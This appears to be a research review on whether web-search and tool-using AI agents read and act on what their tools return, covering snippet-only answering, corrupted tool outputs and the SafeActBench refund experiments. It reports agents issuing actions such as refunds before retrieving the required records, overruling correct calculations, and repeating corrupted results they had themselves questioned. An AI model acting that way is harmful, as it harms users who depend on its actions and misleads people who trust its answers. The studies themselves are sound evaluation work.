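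### When the results steer the recommendation

The logs show how often models recommend the brands their searches return, while the experiments show whether changing a brand's details changes the recommendation. In the logs, models pass over most of the brands they retrieve and recommend others that don't appear in the results. In the experiments, a difference of a tenth of a star in a product's rating can change which one the model picks. Passing over most brands doesn't show that a model ignored their details, because even an assistant that weighed every price and rating perfectly would reject most of what it found.

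The experiments also make the information unusually easy to use. Every product in a list has the same few attributes in the same format, and the request is often to choose one of the products. In a real search, a heater's price, rating and recall notice might be on three different pages, and the assistant has to notice that they concern the same product. The strong effects of price and rating show that models can act on product information, but not how often an assistant does so after running its own search.

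Search results influence recommendations most clearly when the model does not already favour a product, or when the results include a simple reason to prefer one product to another. They probably have less influence when the model was already likely to recommend a suitable brand and the results merely mention alternatives. In that case, the model may even include the brand in its first query, and the search will then return pages about it.

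## Do assistants with web search read and use what they find?

Nobody can say for certain which heater an assistant should recommend, but a factual answer is easier to judge, especially if the fact changed after the model's training ended. If a footballer has changed clubs since then, an assistant that names the new club almost certainly found it by searching. One that names the old club relied on either what the model learned in training or an old web page.

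Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers reported for any of the models used. The facts include athletes' transfers, deaths, company revenues, changes of senior executives and new clauses on drug labels. Each has an outdated value and a current one. The main model could still guess some current values, answering 24 of 103 questions correctly without searching.

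That model was GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and it used OpenAI's web search. In one run, the researchers gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the results, and answered yes, citing PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

Luna may have relied on an outdated page from its search results rather than ignoring them. It had searched only PayPal's own site and had put Chriss's name in the query, and that search will tend to find old pages about Chriss in the job. We would have to rerun the question without those results to know whether Luna used them.

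### Does the assistant search at all?

Luna searched in all 1,747 of its runs on these facts. Other assistants search less reliably. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and 200 about news from two days in November 2025. As far as the researchers knew, the models' training had ended before those days. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those 39 right. On another 90, it answered "not enough information" without searching.

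The comparison between companies is not entirely fair, because the researchers meant to tell every model to search only for current information or obscure facts, but a coding mistake left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". When a question had no such cue, GPT-5 mini and Grok were noticeably worse at deciding whether to search. All five models are now old, so the particular rates matter less than the fact that an assistant can have a search tool, lack the answer, and still not search.

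### Answering from the list of results

Luna always searched, but it opened no page in 53.6% of its runs. To compare it with other models, Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six configurations using open-weight models the same ten search results for each fact. The results always included a page with the current answer, which the researchers added if the search engine had not ranked it in the top ten.

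| Model | Runs in which it opened no page | Correct answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9% | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with extended reasoning | 56.5% | 89.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.6% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.0% | 85.8% |

Luna opened no pages in 9.9% of these runs, compared with 53.6% when it used OpenAI's search. How much a model reads therefore depends on the search tool as well as the model. OpenAI's tool returned about 23 results per search, which may have given Luna less reason to open any of them.

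The differences in accuracy are much smaller than the differences in reading. Gemma without extended reasoning opened nothing in almost two-thirds of its runs and still got 92% of its answers right. The accuracy figures exclude replies in which the model said it could not verify the answer. This makes Qwen3 8B look more accurate, since it had only 155 graded answers, compared with 213 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

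At least one snippet gave the current value for 91% of the deaths, 90% of the financial facts and 72% of the transfers, so the model often had little to gain from opening the page. For drug labels, however, the snippets contained the new clause only 8% of the time.

Transfers were difficult because the snippets for 70% of them also mentioned the old club, so a model that read only the snippets often had to choose between two clubs.

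Runs that relied on snippets gave outdated answers more often. Across all seven configurations, the answer was outdated in 6.4% of the runs that opened no page (87 of 1,366) and 1.3% of those that opened a page and cited it (8 of 632). For transfers, excluding Luna, the rates were 20.2% and 2.1%, though the second is based on one outdated answer in 48.

The fivefold difference is correlated with reading depth, but reading may not have caused it. Qwen3 8B opened the fewest pages and was also the least accurate model, so it contributes many runs to the snippet-only group and probably more than its share of errors. The models also chose which pages to open, and they may have opened pages more often for facts that were easy to check.

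Ordinary users might see more errors than these rates suggest. Most test prompts required a final line in a fixed format, with "cannot verify" as an option. In a separate check without search, requiring that line made Luna 17.5 percentage points less likely to accept a false claim than in free prose.

### Putting the page in the prompt

Walters and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of models choosing what to read. For each of 50 claims that a player still belonged to a former club, they put the player's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted these claims. The totals vary because the models sometimes returned an empty reply.

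| Model | No evidence | Ten search results | Current page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Supplying the page is an intervention, so the difference between the last two columns can't come from easier questions or better models. Gemma had opened no page in any of its 14 failures with search, and all 14 disappeared when it had the page. Qwen3 8B accepted the false claim eight times even with the page in front of it. (Walters and colleagues examined such failures layer by layer inside the models, which a later section covers.)

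Supplying the page also removed the list of ten search results, some of which mentioned the old club, so reading the page was not the only difference between the conditions. In the search condition, models sometimes couldn't open a listed page because the researchers had stored only about four of the ten for each fact. The experiment shows that these models usually answer correctly when given only the right page, but not how many errors they would have avoided by opening it during a search.

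In the first column of the table, Qwen3 8B accepted the old club once in 50 attempts with no evidence and 16 times in 49 with search results. If its mistakes came from ignoring the search and answering from memory, it should have made them without the search too. The low number with no evidence doesn't show that Qwen had the right club in memory, since a model that replies "cannot verify" to everything never accepts a false claim. But the search clearly changed its answers, often for the worse. Either Qwen relied on the outdated snippets, or having any search results made it more likely to commit to an answer.

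### Listing a page, opening it and finishing the answer

Answering from snippets is riskier when a question needs facts from several documents. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, gave GPT-5 mini a search tool that returned five short snippets and a second tool for reading the full passages. At the minimum reasoning effort, the model answered 21.5% of HotpotQA questions, 26.1% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 61.7% of MuSiQue questions without opening any passage.

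| Question set | Correct when it opened nothing | Correct over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 58% | 80% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42% | 64% |
| MuSiQue | 23% | 34% |

The model may have skipped reading on the questions it found hardest, so this table has the same weakness as the comparison of reading depths. But when Roh and Han forced the model to read on the questions where it had opened nothing, it got more of them right (see the later section on this test). At least some of the errors therefore came from not reading.

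*DeepStress* (2026) gave search agents only false documents about the fact in question, and the agents still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly. Some of those correct answers probably came from memory.

Thinking for longer had opposite effects on two models. GPT-5 mini made fewer errors of this kind at medium reasoning effort. But when Roh and Han gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 1,024 tokens for thinking, it skipped reading more often, by 6 percentage points on HotpotQA, 25 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 43 on MuSiQue. It also gave 44 to 73 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions. Both models are small and dated, so newer ones may behave differently.

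An agent can also fail after the right page appears in its results, and *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* distinguishes the stages at which this happens. The researchers chose browsing questions that two agents, built on Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, had answered wrongly from memory. In half of the runs, they put the agent's wrong answer back into the conversation. They compared unaided search with the two insertions described earlier, listing the right page first and supplying the decisive passage.

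| Measure | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Right page appeared in the agent's own search | 44% | 31–42% |
| Agent opened a decisive source in its own search | 24–32% | 8–19% |
| Agent opened a decisive source with the right page listed first | 36–40% | 38–46% |
| Gain in accuracy from listing the page first | 22 points | 10 points |
| Gain in accuracy from supplying the passage | 57 points | 26 points |

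(The ranges cover runs with and without the earlier wrong answer.)

Even when the right page was at the top of the list, both agents left the decisive sources unopened more than half the time. Nemotron's 10-point gain could be due to chance. In a larger comparison, returning 20 results per search instead of five found 8.6 percentage points more of the right documents, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 6.

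The researchers also ran a counterfactual test of the decisive passage itself, comparing it with a neutral passage in the same place. The decisive passage raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer, so its smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean it made less use of the passage. When it gave a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26. These numbers come from only about 25 questions per agent, but the distinction is useful because an accuracy score doesn't separate agents that neglect the evidence from those that never stop searching.

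The models did far better when the researchers removed the search tools and put the passages in the context. They tested 1,843 combinations of model and question, again using only questions the model had answered wrongly from memory. They compared passages containing the answer with neutral text of about the same length. When the conversation already contained a hesitant version of the wrong answer, the passages containing the right one raised accuracy by 93 to 96 percentage points for three of the four models and by 69 points for Nemotron.

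Other text in the conversation can weaken the effect. When the user insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, Nemotron's accuracy with the same passages fell by 33 points and gpt-oss-120b's fell by 13. Nemotron mostly switched to the user's answer, while gpt-oss more often declined to answer. The other two models each lost less than four points.

### Searching, or confirming a guess?

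An agent may use search differently when it already has a good guess. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well agents find information, using obscure questions that should take a long time to answer with a web browser. *LiveBrowseComp*, by researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools in at least one of four attempts.

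The researchers argue that agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web mainly to confirm it, which they call "intrinsic knowledge dependence". The main evidence is the blocking test described earlier, in which agents averaged 26.1% closed-book but 6.2% with search and no supporting documents. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports the same interpretation.

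That result rules out the simplest version of the claim, that the agents ignored what they retrieved and answered from memory. If they had, blocking the supporting documents would have left their scores near 26.1%. The scores fell by about 20 points, so something about searching changed the answers, though the agents did not use the search the way they should use evidence.

The more careful claim is that agents need the web to confirm their guesses, and abandon correct ones when it doesn't. The results fit this claim, but the documents left in the index could also have misled the agents. It can also be reasonable to drop a guess after twenty searches find no support for it, since there would usually be some evidence for a correct answer.

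The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told the models to commit to an answer and make their best guess when uncertain. The default search prompt asked for cross-checked evidence and told them to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed both prompts perfectly would guess more in the closed-book test, and with four attempts per question, guessing improves the chance of a right answer. The scores count only right answers, so they don't distinguish agents that declined to guess from agents misled by the documents.

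*Search-G1* (2026), which trains agents to search selectively, similarly warns that an answer may change only because the model copied from the context or because the edit disrupted it. A better version of the blocking test would use the same instructions in both conditions and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

*LiveBrowseComp* also reports that four models used the supporting evidence they retrieved only 25% to 32% of the time. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. But a model can mention a document that has no effect on its answer, or use one to rule out a candidate or choose a better query without mentioning it. Measuring each document's influence would require replaying the runs without it.

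More than half of the agents' queries contained ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. Good human researchers also search for their hunches, so this doesn't show whether the agents use what they find. A better test is whether an agent would give up a hunch if a result counted against it.

The new benchmark provides better evidence, and it is more favourable to the agents. Each of its 335 questions depends on a fact published in the previous 90 days, and the researchers left out widely reported events. With search, the eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest. Without tools, every model scored below 2%, so almost all of the correct answers they gave with search must have depended on it.

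The same models had scored 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. Human searchers found the two benchmarks about equally hard, solving 30% of one and 31% of the other, so knowledge from training probably inflates the models' BrowseComp scores. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but in its own results DeepSeek v3.2 drops by 14 points, and the largest drop, for Seed 2.0, is 36. The evidence that BrowseComp overstates how well agents search is much stronger than the evidence that they don't really search.

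Products can differ widely on questions about recent news, where memory is little help. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), models did poorly without internet access. With their companies' own search services, GPT-5.2 scored 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40%. The benchmark could not control how many searches each service ran, so the gap may not reflect how well the models use what they find.

### When the search results disagree

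Newer and larger models seem to have a different main problem. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on 144 questions whose answers change quickly. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%. The researchers then reran the questions that these two models had got wrong despite having search, to find where each failure occurred.

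The researchers first reran the model with only the documents that support the right answer. If it succeeded, they ran it again with those documents plus everything else the search had returned. A model that passes the first rerun and fails the second can use the right evidence but fails to answer correctly when other documents are included. Separately, they checked whether the original search had found the necessary evidence.

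Among the reviewed failures, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's and all of Gemini's involved a problem after retrieval, but only 27.8% and 23.1%, respectively, involved a failure to find the evidence. Some failures involved both. Most of the problems after retrieval arose because documents conflicted, not because the model couldn't understand the right one.

The reported percentages and p-values imply that this analysis covers only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The method also needs a control for chance. A model that answers a question correctly half the time could easily pass with the right documents and fail with the full set, even if the extra documents had no effect.

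Still, a second experiment supports the main finding. It used a fixed set of documents and always gave the model the right evidence. GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when it received only that evidence. Adding outdated pages lowered accuracy to 64.6%, and also adding pages about similar but different questions lowered it to 55.6%. With fabricated pages and old pages with new dates added as well, accuracy fell to 43.1%.

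Search can therefore make a good model less accurate. GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search, 41.0% with the outside search service Tavily, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. This resembles the drop in the *LiveBrowseComp* blocking test, but the prompts that Hu and colleagues publish don't encourage guessing, so a difference in instructions is a less likely explanation. All of the loss with Tavily came from one set of 31 questions, where GPT-5.4 got 17 right without search and six with it. Its total on the other 113 questions did not change. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B improved with every search service, but it started from a much lower score of 16.7% without search.

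*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found similar variation in a broader comparison. The researchers reran prompts for which an agent had chosen to search, this time with search switched off. Searching generally improved the answers, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model and the measure of quality.

Hu and colleagues also tested what makes a model believe one document over another by swapping details attached to the documents while leaving their text unchanged. Swapping the dates of the correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses of the correct and fabricated pages lowered it by 23.6 points. Dates and addresses are sensible things to consider, but the models relied on them heavily even when the text gave them other ways to check. A model might therefore believe an old heater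 notice that a website had reposted with today's date over the regulator's current one.

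## Do tool-using agents act on what their tools return?

Besides searching the web, an agent may run code, crop an image, query a company's database or operate a simulator. Some tools change things outside the conversation, such as by issuing a refund or sending a document, so an agent that ignores what they return can do more harm than one that writes an outdated sentence. The right output is also often easier to define than in web search. A sum, for example, has one answer regardless of which source the model finds credible.

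### Do tools change which questions an agent gets right?

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, describe an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a street-food photo. It wrote and ran a short program before answering, but the program only reloaded and displayed the original photo, so its output contained nothing new. A model with no tools answered correctly on its first attempt.

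The researchers tested two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to manipulate images and do calculations. They ran each agent normally and then with a prompt that forbade code. The table covers the questions on which the agent called a tool in the normal run.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
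| Wrong without tools, right with them | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right without tools, wrong with them | 9.4% | 4.0% |

DeepEyesV2 got as many questions right only with its tools as it did only without them. These questions made up nearly a fifth of the total, so the tools may have influenced individual answers even though they didn't raise overall accuracy. But without a second normal run for comparison, we can't tell how many answers would have changed by chance. We would also expect equal gains and losses if the agent's answers to some questions simply varied from run to run, whether or not it could use code.

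Guo and colleagues also trained a model without any tool calls in its training data. Of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93% were also solved without them, either by this model or by the agent with its tools removed. For Thyme, the figure was 96%. These figures slightly overstate performance without tools, because each question gets two tool-free attempts.

In another test, the researchers edited the agents' runs to keep only the tool call or only its result. On a set of chart questions, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with both, 87.1% with only the call and 80.2% with only the result. The call seems to have mattered more than the result. However, DeepEyesV2 was trained on examples in which a call comes before each result, so a result without its call may have disrupted it, much as Ding's placeholder disrupted a ranking model.

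In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tampered with the tool output of agents that crop a large photo to find a small object. They masked each crop, replaced it with random noise, swapped it for a crop of another part of the photo, or removed it. Their own agent, CodeV, changed its final answer in 8.0% to 9.6% of cases, depending on the type of tampering. Of the two other agents, DeepEyes changed its answer in 4.7% to 5.8% of cases and Pixel-Reasoner in 1.0% to 4.2%.

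CodeV's written reasoning changed far more often, in 79% to 90% of cases. Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV does rely on its tools. Its answer usually stayed the same despite the damage because it found another way to reach it, such as answering without a crop. This resembles preemption, since the crop may well have produced the original answer while the photo it came from was still in the context as a backup. Hiding the object in both the crop and the photo would show whether the answer depended on seeing it at all.

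DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner also had less reason than CodeV to respond to their crops, because an agent should ignore a crop that misses the object in question. Among correct answers, the crops showed the object only 57% of the time for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner, compared with about 80% for CodeV, which was rewarded in training for relevant crops.

These agents are small models with about seven billion parameters. Their image tools also mostly alter a picture the model already has, so the results are weak evidence of how agents use tools that return facts the model could not otherwise get.

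### When the model overrules the calculation

A calculation is a harder case to excuse, because the tool can be right when the model's own reasoning is wrong. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give an example. The problem asks for the smallest distance *a* between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9, and wants the value of a². If we write *u* for x², the squared distance is:

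u + (u ÷ 2 − 9)² = u² ÷ 4 − 8u + 81

This has a minimum of 17, at u = 16. The model's code returned 17, but the model answered 18, the value it had already reached in its written reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this error "Tool Ignored".

Researchers used a language model to check more than 32,000 runs by open models trained to write and run code while solving mathematics problems. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool's result. In more than half of these conflicts, the model kept its own conclusion. For every combination of four models and four problem sets, the model rejected a correct tool result in at least 15% of the errors.

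These are percentages of the errors, not of all the problems. If a model solves 80% of a set, 15% of its errors is 3% of the set. We would also need to know how often the model got the right answer by overruling the tool. The model writes the code, so the code can run correctly and still do the wrong calculation, and Xu and colleagues warn against accepting every result.

### A refund without the evidence for it

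Suppose a customer with two charges of $49.99, C1 and C2, asks an agent to refund the duplicate and send a confirmation. Before refunding C2, the agent has to establish that C2 is the duplicate, that it currently qualifies for a refund, and how much it was for. If the agent looks up only C1, sees $49.99 and refunds C2, the payment goes through and the amount is right. But the agent retrieved nothing about C2, so it would have made the same refund even if C2's record showed that the charge did not qualify.

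The same problem can affect the next step. If the refund tool returns the reference R42, the confirmation has to include R42, not a reference from another refund.

This example is adapted from Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *From Evidence to Action*, introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases with fictional records. Software checks whether the agent retrieved the required facts about the right item before it acted. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses.

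In tasks that called for one action, agents acted before retrieving all the required evidence in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted. When they retrieved the evidence first, they completed the task correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness.

Most agents can also recognise a justified action when they are given the evidence. Lin and colleagues gave three of the combinations all the evidence for 100 valid actions and asked whether each action was permitted, and they were right 95% to 99% of the time. When they had to find the evidence and construct the action themselves, they succeeded in 28% to 52% of the same cases, a gap of 43 to 69 percentage points.

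That comparison changes two things. In a second experiment, using different cases, the researchers proposed the action in both versions, so the agents only had to find and judge the evidence. The same three combinations then had gaps of 11, 13 and −10 points. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from constructing the action rather than judging the evidence.

### Taking the decisive record away

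An agent that acts too early might still respond to a record if it saw one. To test this, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 single-action cases and left the task and tools unchanged. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, but not Claude or GPT.

Removing the record reduced the agents' probability of acting by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in about half of the runs without it. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted without the record, they had queried the tool that normally supplies it. They may not have noticed that it was missing, because they may have asked the tool about a different item.

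For 22 of the 43 cases, the researchers also altered a record so that it ruled the action out, which lowered the probability of acting by 55 to 70 percentage points. Because these cases were only a subset, this drop can't be compared directly with the effect of a missing record. On matched cases in a second harness, the two conditions gave similar results. DeepSeek acted in 5 of 20 cases under each, and GLM acted in 5 of 22 with the record missing and 6 of 22 with it contradicted.

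The researchers then varied how the agent learned about the missing record. The table shows how many of the 43 runs ended in an action.

| Condition, with the record missing in each | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| General warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Relevant tool responses presented together | 18 | 14 | 13 |
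| Requester says the record was checked and is satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

In the last row, an assurance from the requester restrained all three agents far more than the missing evidence did by itself. This is surprising because an assurance should, if anything, make an agent more willing to act. Lin and colleagues describe the agents as responding to a conflicting claim, but don't say how the agents interpreted it.

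The claim may point the agent to the record, much as a recall question does, and the agent then notices that the record is missing. The weak effect of the general warning, which named no record, fits this explanation. But the agents may have found the assurance suspicious. Testing a sentence that mentions the record without vouching for it would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Calling results useless and searching on

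The missing-record test does not show whether the agents recognised the problem. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured an agent's judgment of its evidence separately from what it did next. Agents could take up to eight actions to answer a question using a small collection of paragraphs. In some runs, the search tool failed and every search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question.

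After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so it could not affect the agent's next step. The seven agents called the failed tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions.

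The agents would often have done better to stop and answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results on each of 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of them, but left alone it answered only one. Smaller models would have gained less from stopping. Those with seven or eight billion parameters were right 15% to 17% of the time if they answered then, and at most 7% of the time if they continued.

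An agent might stop because bad results have accumulated or simply because it has been searching for a while. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answers now, if every result so far was useless) − P(answers now, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

Δ should be positive if an agent stops because bad results accumulate, and zero if only the number of steps matters. For the four open models tested without help, it ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative value can be sensible, since an agent with one useful result has something to base an answer on. But in a separate analysis of the smaller models, each extra useless result lowered the chance of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

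The original prompt did not mention the limit on actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was not obviously a mistake. When the researchers added both facts, the smaller models did answer, but mostly on the last permitted action. Doubling the limit moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth.

Extended reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop early regardless of the evidence. The model answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool never worked, but it also answered before seeing a real result on 47% of questions when the tool recovered after two failures. Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. When compared at the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer after a longer run of failures than after a shorter one, though it still often used up its actions.

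Unrelated paragraphs are easy to dismiss, and a real search tool is more likely to return something on the right topic that lacks the answer. Agents recognised such failures less reliably, but still rarely stopped. After five useless judgments, they answered on 2% to 23% of questions. (A rule in the harness can force the agent to stop, which a later section discusses.)

### The right number in an unopened report

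Agents can also fail to use helpful output when they have to fetch it. Many harnesses save a long tool output to a file and give the model an index so it can open the parts it needs. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry, and 158 multiple-choice questions, many with options that differ only in the last digit.

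The simulator always produces the same output from the same input. The researchers could therefore rerun all 11,007 simulations that the agents had requested and find where each wrong answer arose. For questions with numerical answers, they split success into three stages:

share answered correctly from the tool = (share that computed the right value) × (share of those that saw it) × (share of those that answered with it)

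These are the results for GPT-5.2.

| Stage | Report placed in the context | Report saved to a file |
|---|---|---|
| Computed the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Saw it, if computed | 96.6% | 90.7% |
| Answered with it, if seen | 95.3% | 82.4% |
| Product of the three | 59.8% | 46.7% |

If only the first stage had worsened, the product would have fallen to 57.5%, so most of the loss occurred after the simulator had produced the right number.

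In one run, GPT-5.1 had to find the pH of a solution after a reaction. The simulator's report gave 2.751, which was one of the options. The agent had also asked the simulator to write the pH to a second file, which gave 2.75065. The agent never opened the report. It read the second file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

When the report was in a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed to open it in 42% to 60% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to open it in about a tenth. Reminding models to round correctly did not help, but telling them to take the answer from the report almost eliminated the errors at the last stage.

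In a cleaner counterfactual test, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued from that point with the report either in the context or in a file. Over three repeats of 131 questions, accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the context and 61.8% with it in a file, a difference of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5).

The agents did use their tool's output, but it came from a file that suited the question less well. For many purposes, 2.75065 is a good enough answer, so the loss of accuracy depends partly on having answer options so close together that an error in the last digit matters. The loss also varied by model. GPT-5.4 often skipped the report too, but neither its overall accuracy nor that of the Claude models fell.

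### Agents that follow a broken tool

So far, the main worry has been that agents neglect good information. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents rely on bad information by corrupting what three tools returned to 14 models. In web search, they replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. For a sub-agent, a second model that summarises documents, they replaced a main claim with a false one. For code, they multiplied or divided the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign half the time.

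The table shows how often the models repeated the false content, first across all cases and then across only the cases where the model had been right without the tool.

| Tool | All cases | Cases the model got right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The second column shows the harm more clearly, because in those cases the agent would have done better with no tool. But some of the web-search errors are understandable. A model should generally rely on a search rather than its memory for who currently holds an office, and it can't detect a well-made forgery when every result agrees.

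That excuse doesn't apply to facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading altered results. It also doesn't apply to arithmetic the models could do themselves. They solved 85.3% of the problems without a tool, but when the tool returned a wrong number with the correct sign, they adopted it about half the time on problems they could solve.

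Models also adopted a corrupted calculation much more often when it came from the code tool than when the user supplied the same output. In some reasoning traces, the model questioned a result and even gave the right value, but its final answer repeated the wrong one without a warning. As in the test with the failed search tool, an agent can recognise bad evidence without acting on it.

A smaller check of web search included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The models repeated the false answer about half the time, including on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. Corrupting two tools in the same task lowered accuracy further. Six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They averaged more than 98% accuracy when both tools returned correct outputs, but 20% to 26% when both outputs were wrong.

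### Why more changed answers can mean a worse agent

Tests of neglect tend to count a changed answer as a success, while tests of over-reliance count it as a failure. Suppose an agent can solve 80 of 100 calculations alone, and its calculator's errors are unrelated to its own. If the calculator is right 90% of the time, it gives the right answer on 18 of the problems the agent would get wrong and a wrong answer on 8 of those the agent would get right. If it is right half the time, those numbers become 10 and 40. We can compare three ways of using the calculator, assuming that it and the agent never give the same wrong answer.

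| Calculator's accuracy | What the agent does | Answers changed | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Ignores the calculator | 0 | 80 |
| 90% | Always follows it | 28 | 90 |
| 90% | Follows it only when it is right | 18 | 98 |
| 50% | Ignores the calculator | 0 | 80 |
| 50% | Always follows it | 60 | 50 |
| 50% | Follows it only when it is right | 10 | 90 |

The best agent changes fewer answers than the one that always follows the calculator. With the poor calculator, the agent that changes the most answers performs worst. No real agent can always tell when a tool is right, but it can look for clues that the tool is wrong, such as a reversed sign, a missing record or a search result about the wrong person.

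For the same reason, CodeV's higher rate of changed answers doesn't by itself make it a better agent than DeepEyes. An ideal agent that received a crop full of noise would discard it, look again and keep its correct answer. The better evidence for CodeV is that its crops more often showed the right object.

A useful test therefore needs both outputs that should change the agent's behaviour and outputs that should not. The missing-record experiment includes both. In the matched cases, DeepSeek acted 41 times out of 42 with the record and 22 times without it. An agent that never acted would pass every case without the record, but it would never issue a legitimate refund.

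Xu and colleagues tried to make models more selective about which calculated results they accept. They measured how confident a model was in the code it wrote, then told it to accept the result if confidence was high and to reconsider its reasoning otherwise. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. Part of that gain may have come from telling the models to take the tool's result seriously, so a fair comparison would include a version that always tells them to accept it.

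## Where inside the model does the information lose its effect?

If a recall notice has no effect on the school assistant's advice, the failure could have occurred at any of three stages. In a reading failure, the model never forms a usable representation of the notice. In a transmission failure, it forms one at the notice's position in the input, but the information doesn't reach the point where the model produces the recommendation. In a weighting failure, the information reaches that point but has too little influence on the recommendation.

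The advice could be the same in all three cases, so they are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Liu and Liu therefore looked inside the base Qwen3.5 model. When filings were long, a risk disclosure had almost no effect on this model's recommendations, even though the model still recalled it perfectly.

### How earlier text reaches the answer

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. The list at the last position in the text, after the last layer, determines what the model writes next. A recall notice in the middle of the context can affect the recommendation only if some layers carry information about it to that position.

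Qwen3.5 carries information forward from earlier tokens in two ways. In a quarter of its layers, attention keeps a record of every earlier token and looks up the ones that matter at the current position. The other layers keep a running state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with every token. Because the block doesn't grow, each fact has less room as the document gets longer. Many models, including Llama 3.1, use only attention.

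### What the probes found

Liu and Liu used two probes, which are tools for reading information out of a model's internal numbers. The J-lens turns an internal state into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder breaks the state into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Before looking at any experimental results, Liu and Liu picked 24 features that responded to sentences about risk.

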